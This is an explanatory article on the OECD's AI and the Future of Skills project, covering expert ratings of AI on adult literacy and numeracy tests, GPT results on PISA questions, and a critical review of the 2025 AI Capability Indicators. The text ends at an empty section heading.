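# The OECD's AI and the Future of Skills project: measuring AI against human skills

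## What the project is and how it began

The AI and the Future of Skills project (AIFS) is a research programme of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body in Paris whose members are mostly wealthy countries. The project measures what artificial intelligence and robots can do and expresses the results in terms of human skills so that education and labour ministries can use them. The OECD's Centre for Educational Research and Innovation (CERI) runs the project, and the economist Stuart Elliott manages it.

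CERI sets out two guiding questions on the project's OECD home page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*: which human abilities AI and robots will still be unable to match in the coming decades, and what education and training would allow most people to develop capabilities beyond those of the machines. The project's method follows from the second question's focus on most people.

### Why compare AI with people

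Elliott holds a doctorate in economics from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and did postdoctoral training in cognitive psychology at Carnegie Mellon University, according to the OECD's *Stuart Elliott* profile. He has also led studies of educational tests and occupational certification at the US National Academies. The project reflects this background in trying to answer an economic question about jobs with the kind of test psychologists use.

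Elliott explained his reasoning in 2018 in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*. An economy can in principle run on the work that machines don't do. About 80% of workers farmed two centuries ago. Only a few per cent do now, and the rest found other work. A government therefore learns little from only counting the jobs that AI could take. Elliott wanted to know whether displaced workers could learn the work that remained. Nearly everyone can still do better than an AI that reads only as well as the weakest adults, but if AI reads as well as the average adult, most workers would need skills that they do not have and may never acquire.

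Finding out which is true requires measuring AI and the whole adult population on the same scale, and the OECD already had one for people.

### The adult skills test

PIAAC, the Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies, is the test behind the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills. It covers literacy, numeracy and problem solving with computers. Trained interviewers give it to a representative sample of working-age adults, usually at home. Each session takes one to two hours, including questions about the person's work and background.

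The test questions imitate tasks from daily life and work. In one literacy question, the respondent reads a web page about international telephone calls and has to say when a caller needs a particular code. In a harder one, the respondent looks through search results for books on genetically modified food and has to pick the book that criticizes the arguments on both sides. No keyword in the question identifies the right book.

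PIAAC places people and questions on a single 500-point scale and divides the scale into proficiency levels, with Level 5 the highest in literacy. A person at a given level answers about 67% of that level's questions correctly. An adult at Level 3, for example, also answers more than 90% of Level 2 questions correctly, but fewer than 30% of Level 4 questions. The telephone question is at Level 3 and the book question is at Level 4.

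In 2012, half of working-age Americans scored at Level 2 or below in literacy, and only 12% reached Level 4 or 5. The share at Level 4 or 5 was higher in Finland (22%) and Japan (23%), but even among adults there with a post-secondary degree, it was only 36% and 37%. Elliott (2017), in *Computers and the Future of Skill Demand*, concluded that more schooling might not be enough. He knew of no education system that had lifted the great majority of adults above the level that computers were approaching.

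He acknowledged that the test covers only three cognitive skills and leaves out vision, movement, social interaction and common sense. A result about reading is therefore very little help in predicting the future of nurses or roofers.

### The case against task lists and benchmarks

Economists who study automation usually break occupations into tasks and ask which tasks machines could do. In the best-known such study, from 2017, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne asked AI researchers to label 70 occupations as automatable or not. The researchers worked from descriptions in O*NET, a US database of the tasks and abilities that about 900 occupations require. Frey and Osborne then used nine O*NET variables, such as "originality", to extend the labels to some 700 occupations.

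Nóra Révai, Mila Staneva and Abel Baret of the project team criticise this work in the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* (2021). They argue that its one-line task descriptions give raters little idea of how hard a task is. Judging a whole occupation also requires knowing both AI and how employers design jobs, and they think no expert knows both. A later chapter from the project, *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, adds that a modern economy contains thousands or tens of thousands of distinct tasks, too many to give policy makers a clear picture. It also points out that most tasks mix several skills, which a given advance in AI may affect differently. A short list of capabilities avoids both problems, and it can also help people think about occupations that do not exist yet.

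The best reply appears in Volume 1 itself, where Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, points out that a machine can take over work without having the worker's abilities. Word processors displaced typists without being able to feed paper or change a ribbon, and employers could not have predicted this from the tests they used to compare typists. Davis concludes that the most reliable tests measure how well an AI system does a well-defined task in a particular workplace. His objection is hard to answer whenever the project uses AI capabilities to forecast what will happen to occupations. It is weaker against the project's question about education, because schools teach general skills and could not prepare pupils for thousands of separate tasks.

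The project also responds to the shortcomings of benchmarks, the standard sets of problems on which AI developers compare their systems. The OECD's 2025 blog post *From PISA to AI* gives the example of an OpenAI model that scored 0.893 on MMLU-Pro, a widely used benchmark. Hardly anyone outside the field could say what that score implies for the economy. Benchmarks also go out of date as AI improves. A scale based on human abilities should last longer because those abilities stay fairly constant.

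In the OECD volume, José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist who specialises in evaluating AI, objects to the human baseline that AI researchers often quote. It is usually the average human score, which he considers a misleading threshold. He would prefer a scale of difficulty that does not depend on who takes the test or, failing that, the full distribution of human results. The project has since moved some way towards his view, using benchmark results as evidence where they exist and ranking tasks by their difficulty for AI in its 2025 indicators.

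### The phases of the work

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Pilot: computer scientists judge which PIAAC questions AI could answer |
| 2017 | Elliott publishes the results |
| 2019 | CERI launches the full project, with a six-year plan |
| 2021 | Volume 1 reviews skill taxonomies and tests |
| 2021–22 | Experts rate the PIAAC questions a second time; the OECD publishes the results in 2023 |
| 2023 | Volume 2 reports on further ways of evaluating AI |
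| 2025 | The OECD releases nine AI Capability Indicators in beta form, then a Technical Report on how it built them |
| 2026 | The exposure measure compares AI's capabilities with the demands of occupations |

The Russell Sage Foundation, an American funder of social science, paid part of the pilot's cost and hosted the meeting. Eleven computer scientists took part in the literacy exercise and placed AI at about Level 2, which persuaded CERI to try the approach on a wider range of skills.

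In 2019 the OECD planned to assess AI systematically in 2022 and 2023 and to analyse its implications in 2024. Both were late. The OECD published the indicators in June 2025, using ratings it had finalised in November 2024, and the exposure measure in 2026. Delays this long matter more when measuring AI than when measuring adult literacy, which changes over decades.

### Volume 1 and the choice of tests

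Before assessing more skills, the project team had to decide which skills to assess and which tests to use. CERI put these questions to psychologists and computer scientists at an online workshop in October 2020, and Volume 1 collects their papers. The team hoped the workshop would produce one comprehensive taxonomy (an organised list of skills) and a set of tests to go with it.

Patrick Kyllonen of the Educational Testing Service, an American test developer, presented the strongest candidate, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which is based on a century of data about how scores on different mental tests correlate. People who do well on one test tend to do well on others, which suggests a general ability. The model places roughly ten broad abilities, such as reasoning and spatial perception, beneath this general ability, and about 80 narrow ones beneath those. Kyllonen thought the broad abilities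 were a useful basis for evaluating machines, provided the project added emotional intelligence and collaboration. He also noted the practical advantage that O*NET analysts already rate occupations on a similar list of abilities.

Other psychologists covered what such a model omits or covers in little depth. Filip De Fruyt reviewed social and emotional skills, and Anita Woolley described tests of how well a group works together. Samuel Greiff and Jan Dörendahl surveyed large school assessments, and Britta Rüschoff presented the examinations that German apprentices take. David Dorsey and Scott Oppler proposed having experts rate AI on a sample of occupations from a database such as O*NET.

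On the computer science side, Anthony Cohn reviewed competitions and benchmarks. Guillaume Avrin described how France's national metrology laboratory tests both single functions, such as a robot's ability to locate itself, and complete tasks, such as driving. Yvette Graham discussed machine translation, where researchers have long compared systems with human translators. Lucy Cheke, Marta Halina and Matthew Crosby discussed tests for animals and young children, which cover basic skills that a machine may lack, such as finding a way around obstacles. Tests for adults leave these skills out because every healthy adult has them.

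The contributors disagreed about whether to test abilities. Phillip Ackerman, a psychologist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued against it. An intelligence test helps predict how well a person will learn, he wrote, but does not show whether that person can do plumbing or carpentry. Similarly, a robot arm with great potential can do nothing without the right software. Ackerman wanted the project to use licensing examinations that combine a test of knowledge with a practical demonstration, and he gave the New York barber's licence as an example of the practical part. He conceded that these examinations establish only minimum competence, so they cannot separate an adequate performer from an expert.

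They also disagreed about whether tests written for people can measure machines, and this disagreement did not split them by profession. Hernández-Orallo favoured testing abilities, as Kyllonen did, but thought it unfeasible to apply human tests directly to AI. Davis argued more bluntly that when a person passes a test, the examiner can assume a great deal that the test never checked, but that none of those assumptions is safe with a machine. His example was a Go program that beats champions on the standard 19 by 19 board but cannot play at all on a 20 by 20 board, a change that a beginner might not even notice. Davis had reviewed PIAAC questions for the pilot, so he knew the method first hand. AI has advanced a long way since he wrote, and some of his examples have dated, but it is still true that a high score shows a general ability only if other evidence links the two.

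Elliott's closing chapter gave up the hope of a single taxonomy. He proposed combining tests along two dimensions. One runs from tests that psychologists designed for people to tests of things that AI in particular lacks. The other runs from isolated capabilities to whole tasks. For language, the mixture could include:

- a vocabulary test;
- the Winograd schema, a puzzle for AI about what a pronoun refers to;
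- a school reading question that calls for a written answer;
- a practical examination lasting several hours, in which a German manufacturing technician has to discuss the job as well as do it.

This solution was diplomatic because it included almost everybody's tests. It did not settle what to conclude when an AI system does well on one kind of test and badly on another, and Elliott presented the framework as provisional.

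Eva Baker and Harry O'Neil gave the most practical advice, on how experts should rate AI. The rating method can change the findings because the project relies so heavily on expert judgement. They warned against yes-or-no answers and recommended a short scoring guide, with perhaps four or six points, and training for the raters. They also advised against letting raters discuss their scores and then change them, because any resulting agreement may reflect the group more than the evidence. In the pilot, the experts had rated the questions alone and then discussed them.

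### A "PISA for AI"

Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's director for education and skills, announced the first steps towards a "PISA for AI" in the foreword to Volume 1. PISA is the OECD's test of 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science, and governments use it to compare their school systems. Schleicher had in mind a similar permanent programme that would establish a baseline and track AI against it, so that policy makers could see what changes in AI meant for work and education. Elliott explained that PISA connects schooling with skills, PIAAC connects skills with work, and the new programme would connect human skills with AI.

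The project aims to test AI as PISA tests students, by setting questions and marking the answers, but so far it has depended largely on experts who judge what AI could do or interpret test results that others have produced. In 2025 the OECD still described a battery of tests for AI as something for the future, and its timetable put the first development work on new tests in 2027.

### The project's place in the OECD

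The project is part of an OECD programme on AI in Work, Innovation, Productivity and Skills, known as AI-WIPS. Other parts of the programme examine how AI affects employment and how fast firms adopt it. Germany's Federal Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs finances the programme, and its state secretary was scheduled to help open a conference with the OECD in March 2026. The European Union has also contributed, according to the imprint of the Technical Report, OECD (2025).

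As one reason to measure what AI can do, the OECD also cites the concern with AI's influence on the job market in its Recommendation on AI, a set of principles for trustworthy AI that governments adopted in May 2019. A separate product with a similar name, the OECD.AI Index, tracks how far countries have put the Recommendation into practice. The index, which the OECD (2026) introduced in February, rates countries rather than AI systems, which the project rates. It also measures "national AI capabilities", a phrase that refers to a country's AI ecosystem.

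## Can AI pass tests written for people?

The project first tried to answer this using PIAAC. In 2016, and again in 2021 and 2022, computer scientists judged which PIAAC questions AI could answer, without running an AI system on the questions. Their reading ratings fit what happened in AI research over those years, but their numeracy ratings imply that AI got worse at numeracy, which is implausible.

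### How the experts rated the questions

For the pilot, 11 computer scientists received the test in advance and then met for two days. They judged whether AI could solve each question, answering Yes, No or Maybe. The Maybe category was a problem because some experts used it for real uncertainty and others for a hesitant Yes.

The OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023) covers the second exercise, which also began with 11 experts, six of them from the pilot. The original group recommended most of the five newcomers, so the panel was closer to a professional network than to a cross-section of the field.

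The experts received the questions a week ahead and then had two weeks to rate 57 literacy questions and 56 numeracy questions in an online survey. They rated their confidence that AI could answer each question as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 100% or "Don't know". Nobody had built a system for PIAAC, so the instructions asked the experts to imagine a research team with one year and USD 1 million to adapt existing techniques. The team would build one system for all the literacy questions and another for all the numeracy questions.

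Ten days after the survey, the group held a four-hour online discussion. Each expert had a sheet comparing their own ratings with the group average, and they focused on the questions that had divided them most. Afterwards they could change their answers. The procedure was a modified form of the Delphi method, in which experts rate alone, see how the group rated, and rate again until they agree. Baker and O'Neil had advised against such revisions in Volume 1. None of the 11 experts changed an answer, so the discussion did not bring the ratings closer together.

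Because ratings of the numeracy questions diverged so widely, CERI recruited four specialists in mathematical reasoning, who rated only those questions in September 2022. Their instructions described the skill more fully, included nine sample questions and raised the imaginary budget to that of a major commercial AI project. The specialists also had to describe the system they had in mind.

### From ratings to a score

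The OECD turned the ratings into scores in several ways, and the choice of method can matter. Suppose that one expert rates a question 100%, five rate it 75%, one 50%, one 25% and three 0%.

The majority rule counts ratings of 75% and 100% as Yes, counts 0% and 25% as No, and excludes the 50% rating. Yes wins by six votes to four, so AI counts as able to answer the question.

The confidence-weighted rule gives a hesitant answer three-quarters of a vote. The Yes side now has 1 + (5 × 0.75) = 4.75 votes and the No side has 3 + 0.75 = 3.75. Neither total is more than five, which is half the number of definite answers, so the question has no majority and drops out of the results. This change cut the number of real numeracy questions with a majority from 53 to 42. A third version also counts each Maybe as half a Yes.

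AI's score is the share of the remaining questions that it can answer. In his 2017 report, Elliott had instead calculated the 2016 scores by averaging the experts' ratings on each question and then averaging across questions. The invented question would add 0.6 points if Yes and No votes were averaged, but a full point under the majority rule. The OECD recalculated the 2016 scores by majority for the later comparison, so its figures for that year differ from Elliott's.

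An average rating of 50% suggests that AI has middling ability, but it may mean that half the experts were sure AI would succeed and half were sure it would fail. A majority vote is easier to compare with human scores, but one expert's vote can change the result from failure to success.

### Literacy

By the majority rule, AI could answer 55% of the literacy questions in 2016 and 80% in 2021.

| Difficulty of question | Number of questions | AI in 2016 | AI in 2021 | Average adult |
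|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 and below | 7 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Level 2 | 15 | 71% | 93% | 68% |
| Level 3 | 23 | 48% | 68% | 43% |
| Level 4 and above | 12 | 20% | 70% | 20% |
| All | 57 | 55% | 80% | 50% |

An adult at Level 2 would answer 41% of the whole test correctly, compared with 67% at Level 3 and 86% at Level 4. AI's score of 80% falls between Levels 3 and 4, and the OECD cautiously describes it as close to Level 3. AI looks more like a Level 4 adult only on the hardest questions. The experts reached a majority on only ten of those, so AI's score of 70% represents seven questions.

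The improvement since 2016 is credible. Large language models such as GPT and BERT, introduced in 2018, transformed text processing. AI's score based on the majority ratings of the six experts who took part both times also rose, from 48% to 85%, so the result does not depend on the change of panel. The statistical tests add little. The OECD calls the rise in the two panels' average ratings significant at p = 0.08, although researchers usually require 0.05, and the test on the six returning experts only just reaches that threshold.

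The experts expected AI to correctly answer 94% of the reading questions that involve finding information in a text and 71% of those that involve relating parts of a text to each other. They expected it to answer only 44% of those that involve evaluating a text, such as judging whether its argument is credible. The average adult also did worst on these, answering 37% correctly.

The panel agreed less than these percentages suggest. One expert's ratings averaged 46% and another's 100%, and a fifth of all answers were "Maybe" or "Don't know". Some experts gave higher ratings because they thought a system could answer many questions by matching words in the question to similar words in the text. Others argued that a system would have to interpret the text's meaning to handle the entire test and similar questions outside it.

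### Numeracy

The experts put AI's numeracy score at between 66% and 73%, depending on how their ratings were combined. That is above the average adult's 57% and close to the 74% of an adult at Level 3. But the experts were split. Five of the 15 gave average ratings of 20% or less, and four gave 80% or more. At least two-thirds of those with a definite opinion agreed on only 18 of the 56 questions. When votes were weighted by confidence, they reached that level of agreement on three.

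The score was also 14 percentage points lower than in 2016. The fall must come from the ratings, since AI had not lost the ability to do arithmetic. A different panel would have reversed the finding. By the majority of the six experts who took part both times, AI improved from 54% to 93% on the Level 3 questions and from 20% to 60% on the hardest. Four of the six raised their ratings, including Kenneth Forbus of Northwestern University, who went from 51% to 98%. Vasile Rus of the University of Memphis went from 70% to 2%, explaining that he had assumed a much more general system the second time.

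Rus's explanation applies to much of the disagreement. One numeracy question shows a salesperson's logbook and asks how much the company owes her for her last trip. The respondent has to multiply the miles by a rate and add a daily allowance. Some experts rated AI's ability to answer it high because a team could train a system on similar tables. Others rated it low, replying that the same system also had to read maps, graphs and photographs, which would take far more work to build. Both groups agreed that a team could build narrow solutions and that general mathematical ability was still out of reach, but they differed over which of the two the OECD wanted them to rate.

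Not every expert followed the instruction to imagine one system for the whole test. The four specialists received clearer instructions and understood the scope in the same way. They also held similar views of AI, but their ratings still ranged from very low to mostly positive because they treated the year allowed for development differently. Research on mathematical reasoning was moving fast in 2022, with new benchmarks and models such as Google's Minerva, and three of the specialists expected a team to succeed within the year. The fourth rated the techniques as they stood, although he too thought AI would probably be able to do the test within a year.

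Another problem is that questions that are easy for people can be hard for AI. One question requires counting bottles in a picture. Most adults find it easy, and the arithmetic is trivial for a machine, but the experts gave it the lowest rating of all. The packaging hides many of the bottles, so the question tests AI's vision. According to the experts' ratings, AI could answer 67% of the easiest numeracy questions and 75% of those at Level 2. An adult at Level 2 answers 89% of the easiest questions. PIAAC's levels are based on people doing worse as questions get harder, so placing AI at a human level in numeracy is misleading where it does not follow that pattern.

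The project tried to separate the skills by asking experts which parts of a task AI could do. Few answered, and the team dropped the question from later exercises.

The experts also raised Davis's objection that passing a test does not prove that a machine has general ability. The OECD accepts this but replies that every test of AI has the same problem. That is true, but the problem matters more here because the project is meant to compare AI with workers, and a worker's test score is useful mainly as a guide to what else that person can do.

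### The forecast for 2026

Three members of the 2016 panel also predicted that in 2026 AI would answer 80% of the hardest literacy questions and 40% of the hardest numeracy questions. The 2021 panel expected, by majority, that AI would answer every question in both tests by 2026. In September 2022, the four specialists predicted that AI would answer every numeracy question within five years.

A direct test would be to give a current model all 113 questions, but a public result from such a test is hard to find. The nearest evidence comes from much harder mathematics. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that an AI system had scored 35 of 42 points, gold-medal level, at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils.

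This makes it very likely that a leading model could do the mathematics in PIAAC. The experts already thought that machines could easily do the calculations. Their main doubt was whether machines could work out the right calculation from a photograph, a map or a cluttered table. Olympiad problems do not test that, because they state the mathematics exactly. The forecast is probably right for literacy and for numeracy questions in plain text, but an Olympiad score is weak evidence either way for questions that depend on pictures.

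### GPT and the PISA questions

The OECD has tested AI systems directly on PISA questions. Its 2023 paper *Putting AI to the test* compares students with two versions of GPT, the family of language models behind ChatGPT. The reading and science scores come from the OECD's *Artificial intelligence and education and skills*.

| Subject | GPT-3.5 (November 2022) | GPT-4 (March 2023) | Students, on average |
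|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 73% | 85% | Below both models |
| Science | 66% | 84% | Below both models |
| Mathematics | 35% | 40% | 51% |

The reading results support the experts' high ratings in literacy, even though GPT-4 was a general product that nobody had adapted to the test. Both models did worse than the students in mathematics, but this was three years before the date by which the experts expected AI to solve all of PIAAC's numeracy questions.

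The models' rate of improvement in mathematics is less clear. In *ChatGPT and PISA*, an OECD blog post, Schleicher gave scores of 28% for March 2022 and 46% for March 2023, a gain of 18 points in a year. The paper reports a gain of five points between November 2022 and March 2023. The two sources also give different scores for March 2023, so neither is a safe basis for a trend.

Two features of the questions also limit the comparison. First, some contain images, graphs or tables, and GPT-3.5 could process only text, so a low score on these questions may reflect missing information as much as weak reasoning. Second, the OECD had already published at least 16 of the science questions, so the models' training text may have included them with their answers. That would give the models an advantage over students sitting PISA, who have not seen the questions before.

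### Checking the experts against a real system

With these 16 science questions, the project could compare expert ratings with a model's actual performance. The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* (2023) reports that experts rated 20 PISA science questions in 2022. The project first asked 12 of its regular experts, then tried to recruit a much larger group, on the theory that individual errors would cancel out. Of the 189 computer scientists it contacted, 63 expressed interest and 33 completed the survey. Payment strongly influenced whether they took part.

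The two groups gave similar answers. The regular experts were 78% confident, on average, that AI could solve the easy questions and 56% confident about the hard ones. The larger group's figures were 73% and 45%. The project concluded that more experts did not add enough to justify the cost and went back to small groups.

GPT-3.5, which was already available when the experts gave their ratings, solved 12 of the 16 questions. The experts had rated 11 of those 12 as likely successes and had been unsure about the other (47%). They had also rated two of the four questions the model failed as more likely than not to be solvable (55% and 62%). The OECD takes this as evidence that experts can assess the state of the art correctly.

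The comparison shows that the experts' ratings were not far out, but it is only weak evidence that they could tell which questions AI would answer correctly. If a rating above 50% counts as a prediction of success, the experts were right on 13 questions, while somebody who predicted success every time would have been right on 12. The experts were also rating what a team could achieve by adapting current techniques, not what GPT-3.5 could do unaided.

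### Occupational tests and direct measures

Tests of literacy, numeracy and science leave out most of what people do at work, so the project tried the practical examinations that certify workers for an occupation, as Ackerman had urged in Volume 1. Experts rated AI and robotics on tasks from fields such as nursing and product design. They judged whole tasks and their subtasks, and in a further study they rated the separate capabilities the tasks require. The OECD saw these tests as a possible way to understand how AI could be used in the workplace, because they involve complex practical work instead of isolated questions. That complexity also makes AI's performance on them hard to rate, since an expert has to judge language, vision, movement and reasoning together.

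The project then turned to direct measures, which are the results of running AI systems on benchmarks, in competitions and in formal evaluations. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2*, a summary on a European Union website, names the researchers who prepared the ground:

- Anthony Cohn and José Hernández-Orallo proposed a way to describe such tests so that the project could choose good ones. Their criteria fall under validity, consistency and fairness.
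- Guillaume Avrin, Elena Messina and Swen Ribeiro reviewed evaluations by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and its French counterpart, LNE.
- Yvette Graham combined the results of language benchmarks into a model of AI's competence in language.

The OECD gives two main reasons for the change. Experts struggled to agree on skills that were not central to current research, such as numeracy in 2021. The exercises also took a great deal of time for the experts and the staff who recruited them. The pace of AI is a further reason for the change, because researchers can rerun a benchmark whenever a new model appears. ChatGPT came out about a year after the 2021 panel finished its ratings and before the OECD published them.

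Direct measures also have gaps. Researchers build benchmarks for problems that interest them, usually ones that are neither easy nor impossible for current systems. Many skills that matter at work attract little research because they offer no obvious profit or are still far out of reach. The project therefore kept its experts but changed their job to selecting and interpreting the results of direct tests, and giving their own judgement only where no good test existed.

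## The AI Capability Indicators of 2025

The project published the first results of this approach in June 2025. The AI Capability Indicators are nine five-level scales, each covering one domain of human ability, from language to handling objects. Level 1 covers things AI has done reliably for years, such as searching for keywords. At level 5, AI can do everything people can do in the domain. The OECD called the release a beta version and promised a full one once it had collected feedback and worked out a procedure for updates.

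### How the experts built the scales

About 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists developed the indicators over five years, working in teams by domain. Fourteen people wrote the Social interaction scale, while Elena Messina wrote the Manipulation scale alone.

Each team began by identifying what makes a task in its domain hard for AI. For manipulation, this includes the object's shape and material, the clutter around it and the time allowed. The team then described five levels of rising difficulty, which had to differ in kind and not just by a few points on a test. A robot at level 2 on Messina's scale can put toy blocks in a container. At level 3 it can set a table, at level 4 it can unload a dishwasher, and at level 5 it can help a person get dressed.

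The teams had very different amounts of evidence for AI's current level. The Vision team was the most systematic. Robert Fisher, Anthony Cohn and Christopher Lochhead drew 120 applications from a database of more than 600 and placed each on the scale. Half were at level 2, three reached level 4 and none reached level 5. The team also rated 32 component skills, using the research literature, a survey of computer scientists and ChatGPT's answers. Both exercises suggested that level 3 was the highest level at which AI performed robustly.

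Other scales rest on much less evidence. Giorgio Franceschelli and Mirco Musolesi found no comprehensive benchmark for creativity and worked from examples of AI systems. Christian Lebiere rated knowledge, learning and memory by examining how AI systems work internally. Messina identified 11 benchmark tasks for manipulation, but no benchmark that fully covers level 4 or 5. The OECD confirms that experts estimated the higher levels even without solid measurements. The evidence is therefore weakest at the top of the scales, where a reader would look to see how far AI is from matching people.

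Twenty-five researchers from AI, psychology and education reviewed the work in late 2024. Some judged whether the whole framework was comprehensive, and others checked a scale in their own field. The OECD thanks 33 people for reviews or advice, and at least seven of them, including Davis and Ackerman, had written for Volume 1, so several of the reviewers may already have known the project well.

### The ratings of November 2024

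The ratings describe the best systems of November 2024, as the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* explains.

| Scale | Level | Systems behind the rating | What they still lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Large language models such as GPT-4o | Sound analytical reasoning |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o; Sony's social robot AIBO | A body and an identity (GPT-4o); social problem solving (AIBO) |
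| Problem solving | 2 | Planning and logic programs | The ability to handle problems in everyday language |
| Creativity | 3 | Google's AlphaZero | Intentions of their own, self-assessment |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Large language models | The ability to evaluate their own knowledge |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Large language models | Learning through contact with the world |
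| Vision | 3 | Systems such as those in advanced self-driving cars | The ability to cope with large changes in lighting or objects |
| Manipulation | 2 | Robot arms in factories | The ability to work in cluttered, changing surroundings |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots, industrial automation | Reliable multi-step work and collaboration with people |

Metacognition is the ability to judge one's own thinking, such as noticing when one does not know an answer. Language models often fail at this and state invented facts with confidence, an error researchers call hallucination.

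All nine ratings are 2 or 3, which the OECD acknowledges is an indirect consequence of how it constructed the scales. The teams put what AI could already do at the lower levels and what it could not yet do at the upper ones, so a rating near the middle was very likely. A 2 or a 3 does not measure how far AI is behind humans, so the ratings alone cannot support the project team's claim in its OECD blog post that AI was "still well behind humans across all scales", though the claim may have been true. The levels of different scales are also not equivalent, so a 3 in Language and a 2 in Problem solving do not show that AI is better at language. For now, the written descriptions are more informative than the numbers, which will become useful when the OECD rates later systems on the same scales.

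### Problem solving, level by level

Kenneth Forbus, one of the experts who rated AI on PIAAC, wrote the Problem solving scale with Patrick Kyllonen. On their scale, a problem is harder when people have done less to prepare it for the machine. An invented example, a hospital that is short of nurses, illustrates the five levels:

1. The hospital supplies a precise list of nurses, shifts and rules, and the system finds a rota that breaks none of the rules.
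2. A specialist states the problem in the usual concepts of the field. The system combines figures with reasoning about how the situation may develop, such as how the wards would fill if the flu season came early.
3. A manager explains the problem in everyday language, and the system has to turn the explanation into something it can solve. It can also reason about people's intentions and about ethical questions when somebody describes them directly.
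4. Nobody states the problem. The system notices from the way the staff deal with each other that something is wrong, and works out how to approach it.
5. The problem involves medicine, law and personal relationships all at once, and it interacts with other problems. The system has known the people for a long time and can resolve conflicts between them.

AI was rated at level 2 because of symbolic systems, programs that follow explicit logical rules. The OECD credits them with superhuman ability in narrow fields such as planning logistics. Language models could take in problems in everyday language, a level 3 ability, but they were brittle, and the kinds of problems they could solve were mostly at level 1. The experts thought hallucination still made an early version of OpenAI's o1 too brittle for level 3, although OpenAI had built that model to reason before answering. The rating therefore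 reflected specialised software that few people outside the field would recognise, and ChatGPT on its own would have scored lower.

### Weak points in the design

The OECD gives two rules for reaching a level. According to its overview, a system must consistently and reliably have "most aspects" of the capability described. According to the chapter on method, AI at a given level can simulate "all aspects" of the capability up to that level. Language models met most of the requirements for level 3 in Language, but they could not reason soundly, they hallucinated, and they could not keep learning after training. They reach level 3 under the "most" rule but would drop to level 2 under the "all" rule. The OECD adds that a specific system may lack some aspects because the ratings reflect the general state of the art. This would reconcile the rules if the whole field had to cover every aspect and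 a single system only most of them, but the OECD does not state this in either chapter.

The Creativity rating shows that rating a field by its best system can mislead. The OECD gave the 3 to AlphaZero, a 2017 program that learned chess and other board games by playing against itself, for its surprising strategies. Readers who see the 3 will probably think of a chatbot writing stories, but the OECD rated language models 2 because they depend on text by people and, in its view, could not produce anything substantially different from existing human knowledge. Level 3 also requires a system to combine ideas from different domains, and its example tasks include winning a point in a political debate and composing an installation of art and music. AlphaZero can do neither task, and it is doubtful that a board-game program has most aspects of this level.

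The teams also disagreed about how hard it will be to stop hallucination. Lebiere expects a solution at level 5 of the Knowledge scale, and the Language team leaves critical thinking until level 5. José Hernández-Orallo and Kexin-Jiang Chen, who wrote the Metacognition scale, expect systems to evaluate their own knowledge critically at level 3. A model that stopped hallucinating would meet a condition for level 3 on one scale and for level 5 on another. The OECD says the experts judged the difficulty differently and that it may harmonise the scales later. It also thinks the scales show the public that hallucination is only one of several obstacles, which is a fair point about public debate but does not help anyone who has to rate a model.

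Some examples fit their levels poorly. Level 5 in Metacognition calls for managing complex trade-offs between long-term goals, including decisions to delegate or abandon a task. Hernández-Orallo and Chen illustrate this level with an assistant that has to find a computer file whose name refers to an eclipse and email it to a colleague. People now give AI agents tasks like this. A rater who relied on the example would rate AI much higher than one who relied on the description.

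"Human" means different things on different scales. Level 5 is ordinary human sight in Vision and a skilled person's performance in Manipulation. In Creativity, AI matches the general population at level 4 and world-class creators at level 5. The OECD lists clearer human baselines among its next steps, but says it may keep some differences on purpose.

Hernández-Orallo, who had objected to the average human score in Volume 1, has since worked on a possible solution. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, define the level of a question by the share of the world's population that would answer it correctly:

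L = −log_B(p)

Here p is that share and B sets the size of the steps. If B is 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and one that one person in a thousand can answer is at level 3. The researchers estimate B separately for each capability from the results of real tests, including PISA, so that a level means the same thing on every scale. This lets them compare capabilities, which is not possible with the OECD's numbers. They find that AI ranks higher against people in knowledge than in its other capabilities.

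Their method relies on a language model to estimate how everyone in the world would do on a test from the results of a group that took it, because no test has ever sampled the whole world. Romero and colleagues checked such estimates against real results for different groups and report low errors for the best versions. They used only text questions, so their work does not solve the problem for vision or robots.

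### The Technical Report and the consciousness scale

The Technical Report followed five months after the indicators. According to its abstract, the OECD also uses it to address feedback from computer scientists and policy makers.

The Technical Report also contains a tenth scale, for consciousness, which the OECD had left out of the beta release. The abstract does not give a reason, but one may have been that researchers have no agreed test for consciousness in machines, so raters would have had little evidence to work from. Ryota Kanai, a neuroscientist who studies consciousness, probably wrote at least part of the draft scale, since he is the only expert on the OECD's list of developers who did not write one of the nine published scales. The EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform mistakenly counts ten indicators, including consciousness, in its summary of the OECD volume.

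### Level 5 as a definition of general intelligence

The OECD also suggests that level 5 on all nine scales could serve as a benchmark for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it describes as AI that matches the full range of human cognitive and social abilities. Policy makers could then use the benchmark to check technology leaders' claims that AGI is close.

The OECD contrasts this with a scheme that Google DeepMind published in 2024, which ranks AI by the share of people it outperforms. Its middle levels start at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a superhuman system "outperforms 100% of humans". The OECD considers such definitions abstract and difficult to measure.

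This criticism also applies to the OECD's own proposal. Its descriptions are easier to picture than a percentile, but the top levels mostly lack tests, so a government could not yet use them to check a company's claim. The OECD looks for the best system in each domain, so nine ratings of 5 might belong to nine different systems, such as a board-game program, a chatbot and a robot arm, which together would not be a general intelligence. The level 5 descriptions reduce this problem, since a robot that can help people in any home would need to see, talk, move and solve problems.

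The requirements for level 5 are also very demanding. An AI system that could do every office job would not reach level 5 on all nine scales if it could not dress a patient or decide for itself to write a bestseller. A government that waited for that rating before preparing for such a system would be too late.

### How the ratings have aged

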